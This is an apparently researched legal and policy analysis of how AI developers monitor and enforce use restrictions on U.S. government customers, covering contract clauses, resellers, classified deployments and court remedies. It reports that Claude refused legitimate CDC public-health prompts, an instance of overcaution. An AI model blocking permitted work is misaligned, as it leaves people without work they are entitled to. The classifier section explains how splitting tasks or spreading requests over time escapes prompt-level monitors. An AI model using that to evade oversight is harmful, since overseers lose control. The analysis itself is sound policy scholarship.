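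The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including agreements that a customer accepts with a click. This may affect a developer's right to look for violations more than it affects the restrictions themselves. Tillipman (2026) writes in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that the June draft let a vendor use government data only to perform the contract, to provide support, or for another purpose that the contracting officer authorized in writing. Checking an agency's prompts against a usage policy does not obviously fit any of these purposes. The final version lets security and maintenance providers see the data, but only as far as the contract requires.

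Tillipman lists refusal patterns among the records that may reveal an agency's priorities or methods, and the final definition of protected usage information closely follows a test she proposed. Even a developer's count of the requests it blocked for one agency might therefore be government data. If so, the developer could keep its restriction but be unable to use its own logs to find out whether the agency had tried to violate it.

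GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update set for November 6. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) wrote that under an earlier planned update, existing Schedule holders would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts. On the same timetable, the deadline would fall in early January 2027. Anthropic has stayed in the civilian market in the meantime. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA expanded its agreement for Claude in late October.

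### A reseller between two contracts

Tillipman gives the example of a company that sells a document analysis tool built on Claude and adds little more than an interface. Suppose a small company sells such a tool to a federal agency under the March draft, so its contract with the agency contains the GSA clause. Its contract with Anthropic is what *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, calls a "non-negotiable click-through API agreement". An API is the connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The agreement requires the small company to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

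The agency uploads purchased location records and asks the tool for a profile of every American in them. If this is legal, the reseller must allow it, because it promised the agency every lawful use and no refusals on policy grounds. But Anthropic's policy forbids the request. The rule that the GSA clause controls does not resolve this conflict, because Anthropic never agreed to the clause, and a contract between the reseller and the agency cannot take away Anthropic's rights. The reseller also cannot license a use to the government that Anthropic never licensed to the reseller.

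The reseller breaches its contract with the agency if it blocks the request, and its contract with Anthropic if it passes the request on. Anthropic could then cut off the reseller's access to Claude, which would disable the tool for all its other customers. Claude might also refuse the request on its own. The reseller would then want to show that the refusal came from the model's weights, which the draft did not require anyone to change, but it cannot examine them. It could rebuild the tool on a model with looser terms, at its own expense. If it had billed the agency while out of compliance, it could also face a False Claims Act suit.

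Anthropic's restriction would bind only the reseller here, so the smallest company in the chain would bear the consequences of a disagreement between the government and Anthropic.

The final clause makes the reseller's position easier. An order for document analysis may not cover profiling Americans, in which case the reseller can decline the request as outside the contract. But the clause's definition of a subcontractor includes any vendor that supplies services in connection with the contract and handles government data. Anthropic seems to qualify, because its model processes the agency's prompts. The reseller would then have to pass the clause on to Anthropic, document its "best efforts" to vet the company, and report any material violation within 72 hours.

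A company that accepted Anthropic's standard terms with a click has little power to make Anthropic accept new ones. BSA, a software industry group, told GSA in comments on the June draft that companies whose services are based on language models probably could not comply without building custom systems for the government. Anthropic could solve the problem by accepting the GSA clause in a version of its terms for resellers, but it would then be agreeing that the clause overrides its usage policy wherever the two conflict.

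## What a developer can see and block after deployment

Whether a developer can notice and stop a forbidden use depends mostly on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, every request passes through systems the developer controls. If the developer supplies a copy for a classified network, it may see none of the requests. A prime contractor's product can use either arrangement, and it puts another company between the developer and the user.

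In the table, the example of a developer-run system comes from OpenAI's February deal, and the example of a copy on a classified network is Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers.

| | Developer's own cloud (OpenAI's claims) | Copy on a classified network (Claude Gov) | Prime contractor's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | Probably OpenAI, but its announcement does not specify | The government or its contractors, not Anthropic | The contractor or the government, plus the developer if the product calls the developer's cloud |
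| Who can read prompts | OpenAI's classifiers, and perhaps its cleared staff | Not Anthropic | Depends on the contractor's agreements on each side |
| Who can change or stop the model | OpenAI | The government, which decides when to install or remove a model | The contractor, plus the developer if it runs the model |
| How a forbidden use comes to light | A classifier flags it or cleared staff notice it | An official, a contractor or a journalist reveals it | The contractor asks or reports, or the developer asks the contractor |

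### Claude Gov on classified networks

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its August order. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so some refusals come from the model itself. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The third layer is the usage policy, which customers agree to.

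Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the real-time safeguards. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Someone in the government or at a contractor can presumably read the scores, but the court did not say who holds them or whether anyone uses them to check compliance with the usage policy.

Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model is static, so an update requires training a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before the Pentagon approves it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The court based its phrase "a purely contractual limit" on these facts.

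The court treated these facts as undisputed, but they come largely from Anthropic's executives, who had good reason to stress how little the company could do because the Pentagon was claiming it could sabotage military systems. In the separate appeals court case, Michael filed a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models even after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that its cleared engineers get access only with the Pentagon's permission and work under its supervision. The Pentagon was still arguing in May that Anthropic might shut off its models at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But in the district court the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and it eventually stopped relying on that theory. That makes the findings fairly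 convincing, since the Pentagon runs the networks and could have shown otherwise.

Anthropic does control how it trains a model before delivery. Michael objected to that too, complaining in The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* that Claude has a "different policy preference" baked into it. Trained refusals work even on networks that Anthropic cannot reach, but they give it little help in enforcing a contract. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to accept some work that commercial Claude may refuse, such as handling classified material, and the Pentagon can reject a model that refuses too much during testing. Anthropic also would not be notified if Claude refused an analyst's request to build profiles of Americans.

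### The Venezuela inquiry

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the operation and during it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, because Palantir's platform and Amazon's Top Secret cloud both offer it. Albergotti thought Claude played no meaningful part.

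Anthropic could not have learned any of this from its own systems. The people involved disagree about how the company found out and what it said.

Albergotti reports that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive soon afterward, at one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved of the use, was alarmed that the company might resist the use of its technology in a military operation, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. A senior official gave a blunter account in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying that an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, reported that an Anthropic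 employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed the model.

Anthropic called the account of the check-in false and said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Hegseth raised the episode when he met Amodei on February 24. Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed any concern to Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

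The district court described what seems to be the same exchange, without naming the operation or the contractor. Michael stated in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the use wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took action against the company, Amodei told officials that Anthropic did not object to the use.

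These accounts differ only slightly. A technical question about how Claude had performed could easily have sounded like disapproval to an executive whose product depended on the model. The Pentagon later used the episode against Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the raid broke the usage policy. Michael himself considered the use clearly permitted.

To detect prohibited uses, a developer in Anthropic's position has to ask someone, and in this episode the contractor passed the question on to the customer as a warning sign. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on a podcast that he immediately imagined a future operation in which "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and put troops at risk. If officials treat questions as threats, developers will probably ask fewer of them.

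In February, a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. Two months later, Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court that the company could not directly see how the military used the model. Anthropic must therefore have based its confidence mostly on what officials and contractors had told it.

Developers sometimes learn of a forbidden use because a contractor asks permission for it. Albergotti recalls an earlier case in which contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies wanted an exception to Anthropic's policy for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic refused. The restriction worked because the contractors asked first, and a contractor that did not ask might never have been refused. Palantir, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. If neither the contractor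 nor the agency tells the developer about a use, the developer may have to rely on journalists, as Microsoft did when press reports led it to review an Israeli military customer.

### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The CDC was using the general commercial model, which has stronger safeguards than Claude Gov. The court order does not identify the prompts, but AI developers often block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens because the answers could help someone make a biological weapon. The CDC may well have run into safeguards of that kind.

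Anthropic said that once it learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission. The fix took some time, and during the contract talks Amodei emailed Michael that the issue was "now almost resolved". The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

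The refusals are evidence that a developer's safeguards can stop a government agency when it uses the commercial version of a model. Government lawyers repeatedly cited them as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence for that. A refusal, unlike a secret violation, is obvious to the user, who can complain and get it fixed. But the safeguards seem to have blocked a health agency's legitimate work, probably because the same words would have been alarming from another customer. Anthropic's wording also suggests that it did not know about the refusals straight away, even though they happened on its commercial product.

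### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement gives it the kind of control that Anthropic lacked. In its February announcement, OpenAI describes a cloud-only deployment with a safety stack that it runs itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that score requests or answers and can flag or block suspicious ones. OpenAI can update them, and it says the setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

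If this works as described, OpenAI has much more power than Anthropic had. It could respond to a new kind of misuse by changing a classifier, whereas Anthropic would have had to train a new version of Claude and wait for the Pentagon to test and install it.

However, running a model in a cloud does not by itself let the developer see how it is used. Anthropic could not see the prompts sent to Claude in Amazon's Top Secret cloud. What the developer can see and block depends on who operates the safeguards and who receives the results. OpenAI says it operates the safeguards, but its announcement does not specify who holds the logs, whether its employees can read prompts, or what they do if they find a violation. Secrecy rules may also prevent cleared researchers from telling uncleared colleagues about a classified operation, so the executives who decide whether to terminate the contract might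 never learn about a violation.

OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require running them on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. This is reasonable for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but a model on a distant server can still pick targets for a weapon that stays connected. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, generated proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. The military would not have to move the model to an edge device if it later removed the human who approves such targets.

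Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo that the district court quoted. He was hardly neutral, as he reportedly wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon announced it was cutting ties with his company. But OpenAI has since released little evidence that would prove him wrong.

The documents Biddle obtained include a "System Oversight" section that might explain who can see what, but the government blacked it out. OpenAI told The Intercept that it rejected the request for "minimal refusal rates". If that is true, it resisted some pressure to loosen its safeguards.

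We learn even less about monitoring from the launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. OpenAI announced the plan on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which says that 3 million civilian and military personnel use the platform. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved the product at the end of August after months of security testing. Passing a security test does not show that OpenAI can recognize a forbidden use.

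OpenAI does not appear to have published an outside audit, a count of blocked requests, or an example of a violation that its staff caught on a classified network. The public record therefore doesn't show whether there have been no violations, the safeguards missed some, or OpenAI found some and could not talk about them.

### Why classifiers struggle with purpose and scale

A developer that sees every prompt still has to recognize which ones violate its use restrictions. Classifiers do this best when the text shows the problem, as in a request for instructions to make a dangerous chemical. But many restrictions depend on why someone is asking, whom the answer concerns, or how often the agency does the same thing, and the text may contain none of this information.

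Suppose an analyst gives the model a table of device numbers, times and coordinates, and asks where each device is overnight. The answers could show where people live or where an army parks its trucks. The table may not show whether the devices belong to Americans or whether the agency bought the data. Even if it did, OpenAI's March wording prohibits only intentional surveillance, so the classifier would still have to infer the analyst's intention.

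A classifier that checks one request at a time cannot detect misuse that depends on scale. A single search for one person's address may be acceptable, but 100,000 such searches amount to mass surveillance, even though each request looks the same on its own. To notice the pattern, the developer would have to connect requests from different users over weeks or months. That requires detailed records of a military agency's requests, which the government has strong reasons to keep from a supplier.

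An agency's software can also divide a task so that the model receives only small steps, such as matching two lists of names, and then combine the results elsewhere. This can happen even when nobody is trying to hide anything. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of one of the company's custom applications. A developer that could read every prompt from such an application would still miss most of what it did.

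Whether a use violates a restriction on autonomous weapons depends on what happens after the model answers. A ranked list of targets looks the same whether an officer reviews it or a program fires at everything on it. To detect a violation, the developer would need to know how the military had connected the model to the weapon, and the prompt is unlikely to include that information.

False alarms add to these problems because forbidden requests are probably rare. Suppose a military system handles a million requests a day, ten of them forbidden, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag nine forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false. Cleared staff would have to read about 1,000 classified prompts a day to find those nine. If the classifier blocked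 requests automatically, it would interrupt about 1,000 lawful tasks a day, and some of them might be urgent.

To address part of the problem, Tillipman suggests that the contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or require special procedures whenever the system produces them. The system might, for example, log every answer that identifies or locates an American and prompt the user to record a reason. A classifier is more likely to detect a name and an address than the user's motive, although it often couldn't reliably identify who is American. But the Pentagon would have to agree to the procedure, and someone outside the agency would have to check the reasons its officials gave.

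### When safeguards block a lawful request

Effective safeguards will eventually block some lawful uses, by mistake or by design. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety stack. Tillipman asked in Washington Technology which provision controls when the two conflict, and concluded that the answer depends on terms OpenAI has not published.

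The published extract makes the Pentagon's use subject to "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of those protocols. The Pentagon could reply that a recently changed classifier is not well established, or that its own operational requirements come first. OpenAI has a stronger case when a block enforces the March restriction on surveillance, and its case is weakest when a classifier mistakenly blocks a permitted task.

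Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would object to technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because its demand for models without usage policy constraints can reasonably be read to cover both. Google's reported promise to adjust its safety settings at the government's request would mostly settle that dispute in the Pentagon's favor for Google's models. Altman told OpenAI's employees that he hoped the company's models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the government wanted. Tillipman takes his remarks to mean that the government tolerates the safety stack but does not consider itself bound by it.

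It is still odd that the Pentagon punished Anthropic over a veto that Anthropic had no technical means of exercising, then signed with OpenAI, which claims it can block requests. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's terms leave the Pentagon to interpret the law and so remove the risk that a supplier will disable the system in the middle of an operation. That is a fair reading of the contract's wording, but if OpenAI really can update its classifiers without permission, it could still interrupt an operation, deliberately or by accident. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI not to do so, or the unpublished terms may limit OpenAI's discretion more than its announcement suggests.

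Until such a dispute is resolved, a request that OpenAI's classifier blocks stays blocked, even if the contract allows it, unless the Pentagon can override the classifier or persuade OpenAI to change it. This gives OpenAI an advantage, but the Pentagon can send the request to a different model. Since May, it has had agreements with several other developers to use their models on its classified networks.

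## Legal remedies when the government breaks a use restriction

Even if a developer can prove that a US agency used its model for something the contract forbids, it usually can't cut off the agency's access or ask a judge to order the agency to stop. With a private customer, it could ask for such an order and often cut off access in the meantime. The developer can claim money from the government, but payment tends to arrive years later, and the sum may be tiny because a forbidden use seldom causes the developer a loss that a court can measure.

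### Where a developer can sue

Nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented, a doctrine called sovereign immunity. Congress has consented to contract claims, but mainly those for money. The Tucker Act lets a company with a government contract seek damages in the Court of Federal Claims. The Contract Disputes Act sets out the procedure for ordinary procurement contracts.

1. The developer submits a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency it is accusing. The claim must explain the breach and state the sum, and the developer must certify any claim above $100,000.
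2. The contracting officer decides the claim. The decision is final unless the developer challenges it.
3. The developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.
4. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

A developer can lose a good case by drafting its claim poorly. CiyaSoft, which sold translation software to the Army, represented itself and left the certification on its first claim unsigned. In *CiyaSoft Corporation*, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals treated that claim as void and counted only a revised version filed six months later. The board also refused to consider whether the Army had used the software for too long, because CiyaSoft had only hinted at this in its claim. A developer that cannot see an agency's prompts would struggle to describe a breach precisely.

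The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot order an agency to stop breaking a contract. Federal district courts can issue orders against agencies in other disputes, but they usually dismiss cases that are really about a contract, because Congress assigned those cases to other tribunals. The usual justification is that one supplier should not be able to halt public business, and that money will fully compensate the supplier. This is reasonable when the government fails to pay for trucks, but it works badly for a ban on surveillance, because the developer wanted to prevent the surveillance.

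A district court judge blocked the government's measures against Anthropic with a preliminary injunction in late March 2026, as Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, and ruled for the company again in August. Anthropic was challenging those measures and did not ask the judge to make the Pentagon obey a usage policy, so the rulings don't show that a court would order the government to comply with one.

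A contractor can also file a claim solely to get an interpretation of the contract. A ruling that "surveillance" includes searching purchased data might help OpenAI more than damages would, since an agency would be unlikely to defy it openly. But the claim follows the same slow procedure, and the agency can continue the disputed use until there is a ruling.

### The duty to keep performing

The contractor normally has to keep working during a dispute. The standard disputes clause requires it to "proceed diligently with performance" until the matter is resolved and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions. Trope explains that the Contract Disputes Act allows agencies to include this duty in contracts and that the defense procurement rules make it mandatory. Commercial contracts rarely include a similar duty.

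Trope's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program for identifying objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel its work on the program. If the contract followed the ordinary defense contracting rules, stopping work would probably have been a material breach, even if Google had a good claim against the Pentagon. Google finished the work and did not seek a follow-on contract.

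A developer might try to get around the duty to keep performing by blocking only the forbidden use and supplying everything else. It could argue that it is still performing the contract, since the contract never entitled the agency to that use. That argument seems good as long as the contracting officer has not decided that the use is permitted. After such a decision, the developer must comply while it appeals, or risk being the party in breach.

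An other transaction agreement can avoid this problem because the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to it. Tillipman explains that the parties may copy the Act's procedures but do not have to. A developer could negotiate the right to suspend service as soon as it finds a violation, or the right to a quick ruling from an arbitrator with a security clearance. It could also agree with the Pentagon on a fixed payment for each breach.

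If the agreement doesn't specify a remedy, however, the developer may be worse off than under an ordinary contract. It could probably still sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, but it would have no ready-made claims process and would have to argue over whether it could stop work. The freedom to write a better remedy helps only if the developer can persuade the Pentagon to accept it, and since January 2026 the Pentagon has been trying to remove suppliers' restrictions altogether.

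### When only the prime contractor has a contract

A developer whose model reaches the government inside another company's product may have no one to sue for breach of contract. Avue Technologies, which sold personnel software to federal agencies, took six years to learn that it was in a similar position.

Avue sold its software through a reseller, Carahsoft, which held the contract with GSA. According to Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS*, GSA added Avue's license to Carahsoft's contract in 2012, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the software in 2015. Avue alleged that the FDA downloaded more than 5,700 proprietary documents and kept using the material after its subscription ended. Avue claimed over $41 million. The FDA replied that its contract was with Carahsoft, and Carahsoft was not interested in getting involved, according to a lawyer's account on Federal News Network.

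The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed the case in 2022. It suggested that the license did bind the government, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software*. But it ruled that a license alone was not a procurement contract under the Contract Disputes Act. In *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit sent the case back because Avue had plausibly alleged that it was a party to a procurement contract. Jenner & Block's *Government Contracts Legal Round-Up* (2024) reports that the board dismissed the claim again that July and, in the alternative, rejected it on the merits. The FDA had paid Carahsoft, and Avue was not a party to the order.

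So an agency can be bound by a license that the developer cannot enforce under the Act. The usual solution is for the prime contractor to "sponsor" the claim, which means bringing it in its own name for the developer's benefit. But a prime contractor has little reason to bring a claim against a valued customer. Palantir reportedly alerted the Pentagon when Anthropic asked about the Venezuela raid, so it would be unlikely to sponsor a lawsuit.

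The developer can still enforce its own contract with the prime contractor in an ordinary court, which can issue injunctions. This may be its best chance of getting an order that stops a prohibited use. It would first have to show that the prime contractor broke a promise, for example by failing to pass on the restriction. Even then, a judge would hesitate to cut off software that soldiers were using.

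### Software companies that sued over license limits

Suppliers have sued the government over broken license terms before, mostly because an agency or its contractors made too many copies. Bitmanagement and 4DD sued for copyright infringement, a claim that does not require a contract with the government. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) and Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) describe these cases.

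| Supplier and customer | Limit at issue | Sum claimed | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiyaSoft, Army | 20 single-user licenses | $17.9 million | Partial win in 2018; amount undecided in June 2022 | Over 8 years |
| Avue, FDA | Use of proprietary documents | Over $41 million | Nothing | About 6 years |
| Bitmanagement, Navy | Cap on simultaneous users | $85.9 million | $154,400 | 8½ years |
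| 4DD, Pentagon | 64 processor cores and 50 seats | Over $5 billion | $12.7 million, then vacated | 11 years so far |

CiyaSoft's case gives developers the most reason to think the government is bound by their terms at all. In 2010 an Army contracting officer with six months' experience paid $96,800 for 20 licenses for software that translates between English and Dari. The license terms came in the box with the discs, and he never read them. The board still held the government to them, because agencies buy commercial software on the vendor's customary terms and a buyer cannot escape a contract by not reading it. A usage policy that accompanies an ordinary commercial purchase should bind an agency for the same reasons, unless another clause overrides it.

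The board was less favorable to CiyaSoft on what the license restricted. CiyaSoft argued that only the brigade that ordered the software could use it, but the license named the "US Government" as the customer. The board wrote that CiyaSoft "needed to clearly say so" if it meant something narrower. A developer relying on an undefined phrase such as "mass surveillance" should expect a similar response.

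CiyaSoft also had a monitoring problem much like Anthropic's. Its software normally contacted the company's servers when someone installed it, which prevented a second installation. CiyaSoft removed this check because the Army's secure computers did not connect to the internet, and instead asked the Army in the license to send a list of installations. The Army never sent one. Duplicate registrations and support requests from strangers made CiyaSoft suspicious, and it later found copies for sale in Kabul and in Mashhad, Iran. When CiyaSoft complained, the Army replied that it could find no copies on its network.

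The Army then argued that CiyaSoft, by removing the check, had failed to limit its own losses. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals rejected this argument in its 2022 decision, finding no legal duty to foresee a breach before performance has begun. That finding protects a developer that gives up monitoring so that its model can run on a classified network, but the developer still lacks the evidence that monitoring would have provided.

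4DD made software that combined health records from different systems. For security reasons, the government's project ran it without its built-in copy detection, so the government had to track its own copies, and a contractor made thousands of unauthorized ones. While 4DD was negotiating payment for the excess, an official ordered every copy deleted. The Court of Federal Claims sanctioned the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence. Bitmanagement, which made software for viewing Navy bases in three dimensions, had a tracking program to limit simultaneous users, but it did not work, and the Navy made the software available on more than 429,000 computers.

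To sue for copyright infringement, the supplier must show that the limit was a condition of the license, so that exceeding it made the copying unauthorized. Breaking a mere promise supports only a contract claim. Bitmanagement won this point in 2021 because letting the Navy copy freely made sense only if the Navy tracked its use. Moreno (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Backs Military In Veterinary Software Dispute*, reports that a subcontractor in a dispute over Army veterinary software lost its contract claim and could not pursue infringement because its copyright registrations were defective.

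Even a supplier that wins cannot use copyright law to stop the government. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), its only remedy is to sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The Federal Circuit has described the government as taking "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license." An agency can therefore exceed its license and pay a fair price afterward. The court confirmed in 4DD's case that suppliers cannot collect extra damages for willful infringement.

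The Federal Circuit vacated 4DD's $12.7 million award partly because the trial judge had considered a later decision to cancel the project, which gave the government the benefit of hindsight. 4DD may yet recover more than that amount. In September, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the company had asked the full court to rehear the case.

### Putting a price on a forbidden use

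Extra copies are fairly easy to price. Bitmanagement multiplied 429,567 copies by $200 each and asked for $85,913,400. The court rejected this because most of those copies sat unused, but its own method was nearly as simple. It asked what license the two sides would have negotiated in 2013 for the use the Navy actually made of the software. The answer was 597 licenses for individual users at $200 and 100 floating licenses, which let any 100 people use the program at once, at $350:

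597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $119,400 + $35,000 = $154,400

The experts took a starting price from earlier sales to the Navy and the number of users from usage logs. The Navy had logs for only two of the three years, so the court assumed that usage in the missing year matched the busier of the other two.

Contract damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. This produces odd results for a use restriction, because a breach can leave the developer better off financially. Suppose a Pentagon office pays a developer for each request, under a contract that bans domestic surveillance, and then uses the model to profile a million Americans. If the office had kept its promise, the developer would have processed fewer requests and earned less.

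The developer could claim damages for harm to its reputation, such as the loss of customers or staff. It would have to prove how much it lost and that the surveillance caused the loss, rather than public dislike of its working with the military at all. Most of the harm fell on the people profiled, and the developer cannot collect damages on their behalf.

The developer could instead seek damages equal to the price of a license that allowed surveillance. But a developer that refuses to allow surveillance would say that it would not sell such a license at any price, which gives the court no figure to work with. Bitmanagement had a similar problem. The trial judge was attracted to its argument that the Navy had gained convenience by having the software everywhere, but the company never put a figure on that convenience and received nothing for it. The government could also point to Google and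 xAI, which accepted "all lawful use" terms. Unless they charged extra for the broader permission, the market price of that permission may be close to zero.

A contract could solve the problem by setting in advance a sum owed for each violation. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. A sum large enough to deter the Pentagon would probably look like a penalty when the developer's provable loss is so small. A right to suspend the service would be more useful than either kind of payment, if the developer were able to use it.

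### Termination and the government's power to keep the technology

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms. In Washington Technology, Tillipman noted that the company had not disclosed how much notice it must give, whether the Pentagon would get time to fix the violation, or how the two sides would resolve a dispute over it. A period to fix violations might serve OpenAI well. The Pentagon could keep its contract by stopping the disputed use, which would bring OpenAI closer to what it wanted than damages would.

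Termination is otherwise a blunt remedy. It comes after the forbidden use and withdraws the model from everyone, including people who use it to translate manuals. Officials know that a developer is unlikely to terminate over one prohibited search. If the developer does terminate and a judge later finds that the government did not breach the contract, the developer will itself be in breach. As a milder step, Avue suspended the FDA's access to its software, then restored it when the agency asked.

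The government may also refuse to give up a technology it depends on. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon had already threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations against Iran after Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, so it was not ready to do without the model even when its leaders wanted to stop using it.

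If a developer terminates its contract, the legal power the government would need to keep using the model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude on a classified network, so the Pentagon could keep using it and leave Anthropic to sue for money. OpenAI says it runs its model itself, in which case it could switch the model off. To prevent that, the Pentagon would need a contract term, a court order or an emergency power that forced OpenAI to continue, and OpenAI could at least contest it before complying. Cloud deployment therefore makes termination a more serious threat, if OpenAI does control the servers.

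### Whether AI terms of use are enforceable at all

Some legal scholars doubt that developers' use restrictions are enforceable at all. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examined the standard terms that AI companies attach to their models. Users regularly violated those terms, but the paper found that no developer had sought damages or an injunction in response. Developers had only suspended some accounts.

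Henderson and Lemley's main explanation is that developers may not own what they claim to license. Copyright protects human expression, but a model's outputs are produced by a machine and its weights may be purely functional. If neither is copyrightable, the developer has no copyright to license. It might rely on contract law instead, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think this might defeat many restrictions, though bans on harmful uses would probably hold up better than bans on building competing models. They think federal laws against hacking and circumventing digital locks offer developers little help.

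The copyright part of this argument applies fully to government customers. Bitmanagement and 4DD could sue without a government contract because they owned copyrights in ordinary software. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon through Palantir would want to do the same, but copyright might not protect the weights, the most important part of the product. The developer may own copyrights in the software that runs the model, but it would have to show that the agency copied that software outside the license. If the model runs in the developer's own cloud, the agency may not have copied anything.

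Henderson and Lemley's contract argument is much weaker against a negotiated agreement. They ask, among other things, whether terms that nobody reads form a contract at all. That question hardly applies to a restriction that Amodei and a Pentagon under secretary exchanged drafts of for months, and CiyaSoft's case suggests that even an unread license can bind an agency. The conflict with copyright law also matters less, because copyright law displaces rights under state law, while federal law governs contracts with the federal government. A promise not to use a model for surveillance does not depend on who owns the weights, either, because the developer is selling access to a service and the customer has agreed to limits on its use.

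State law probably does govern the contract between a developer and a prime contractor, so the same doubts apply to that contract. They also apply to a model's outputs. If an agency gives a local police force a list of names that a model produced, the developer has no contract with the police and perhaps no copyright in the list.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, and would leave many private restrictions unenforceable because they discourage research and competition. Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion about military AI for different reasons. Her objection that remedies come too late is more serious for a signed Pentagon contract than the concern about research and competition.

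### A breach claim as leverage

A claim that would win little in court may still change what an agency does. The government paid roughly $1.7 million for additional licenses after 4DD told it about the excess copies and before 4DD sued. Officials may drop a disputed use rather than explain it to a judge, and an agency lawyer who was already uneasy about the use can point to the contract.

Publicity can also work faster than litigation. In the days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the March 2 amendments to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review. The public was reacting only to the deal's wording. A developer that could show the Pentagon had broken a use restriction would have a stronger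 complaint to publicize, and Congress might take an interest too.

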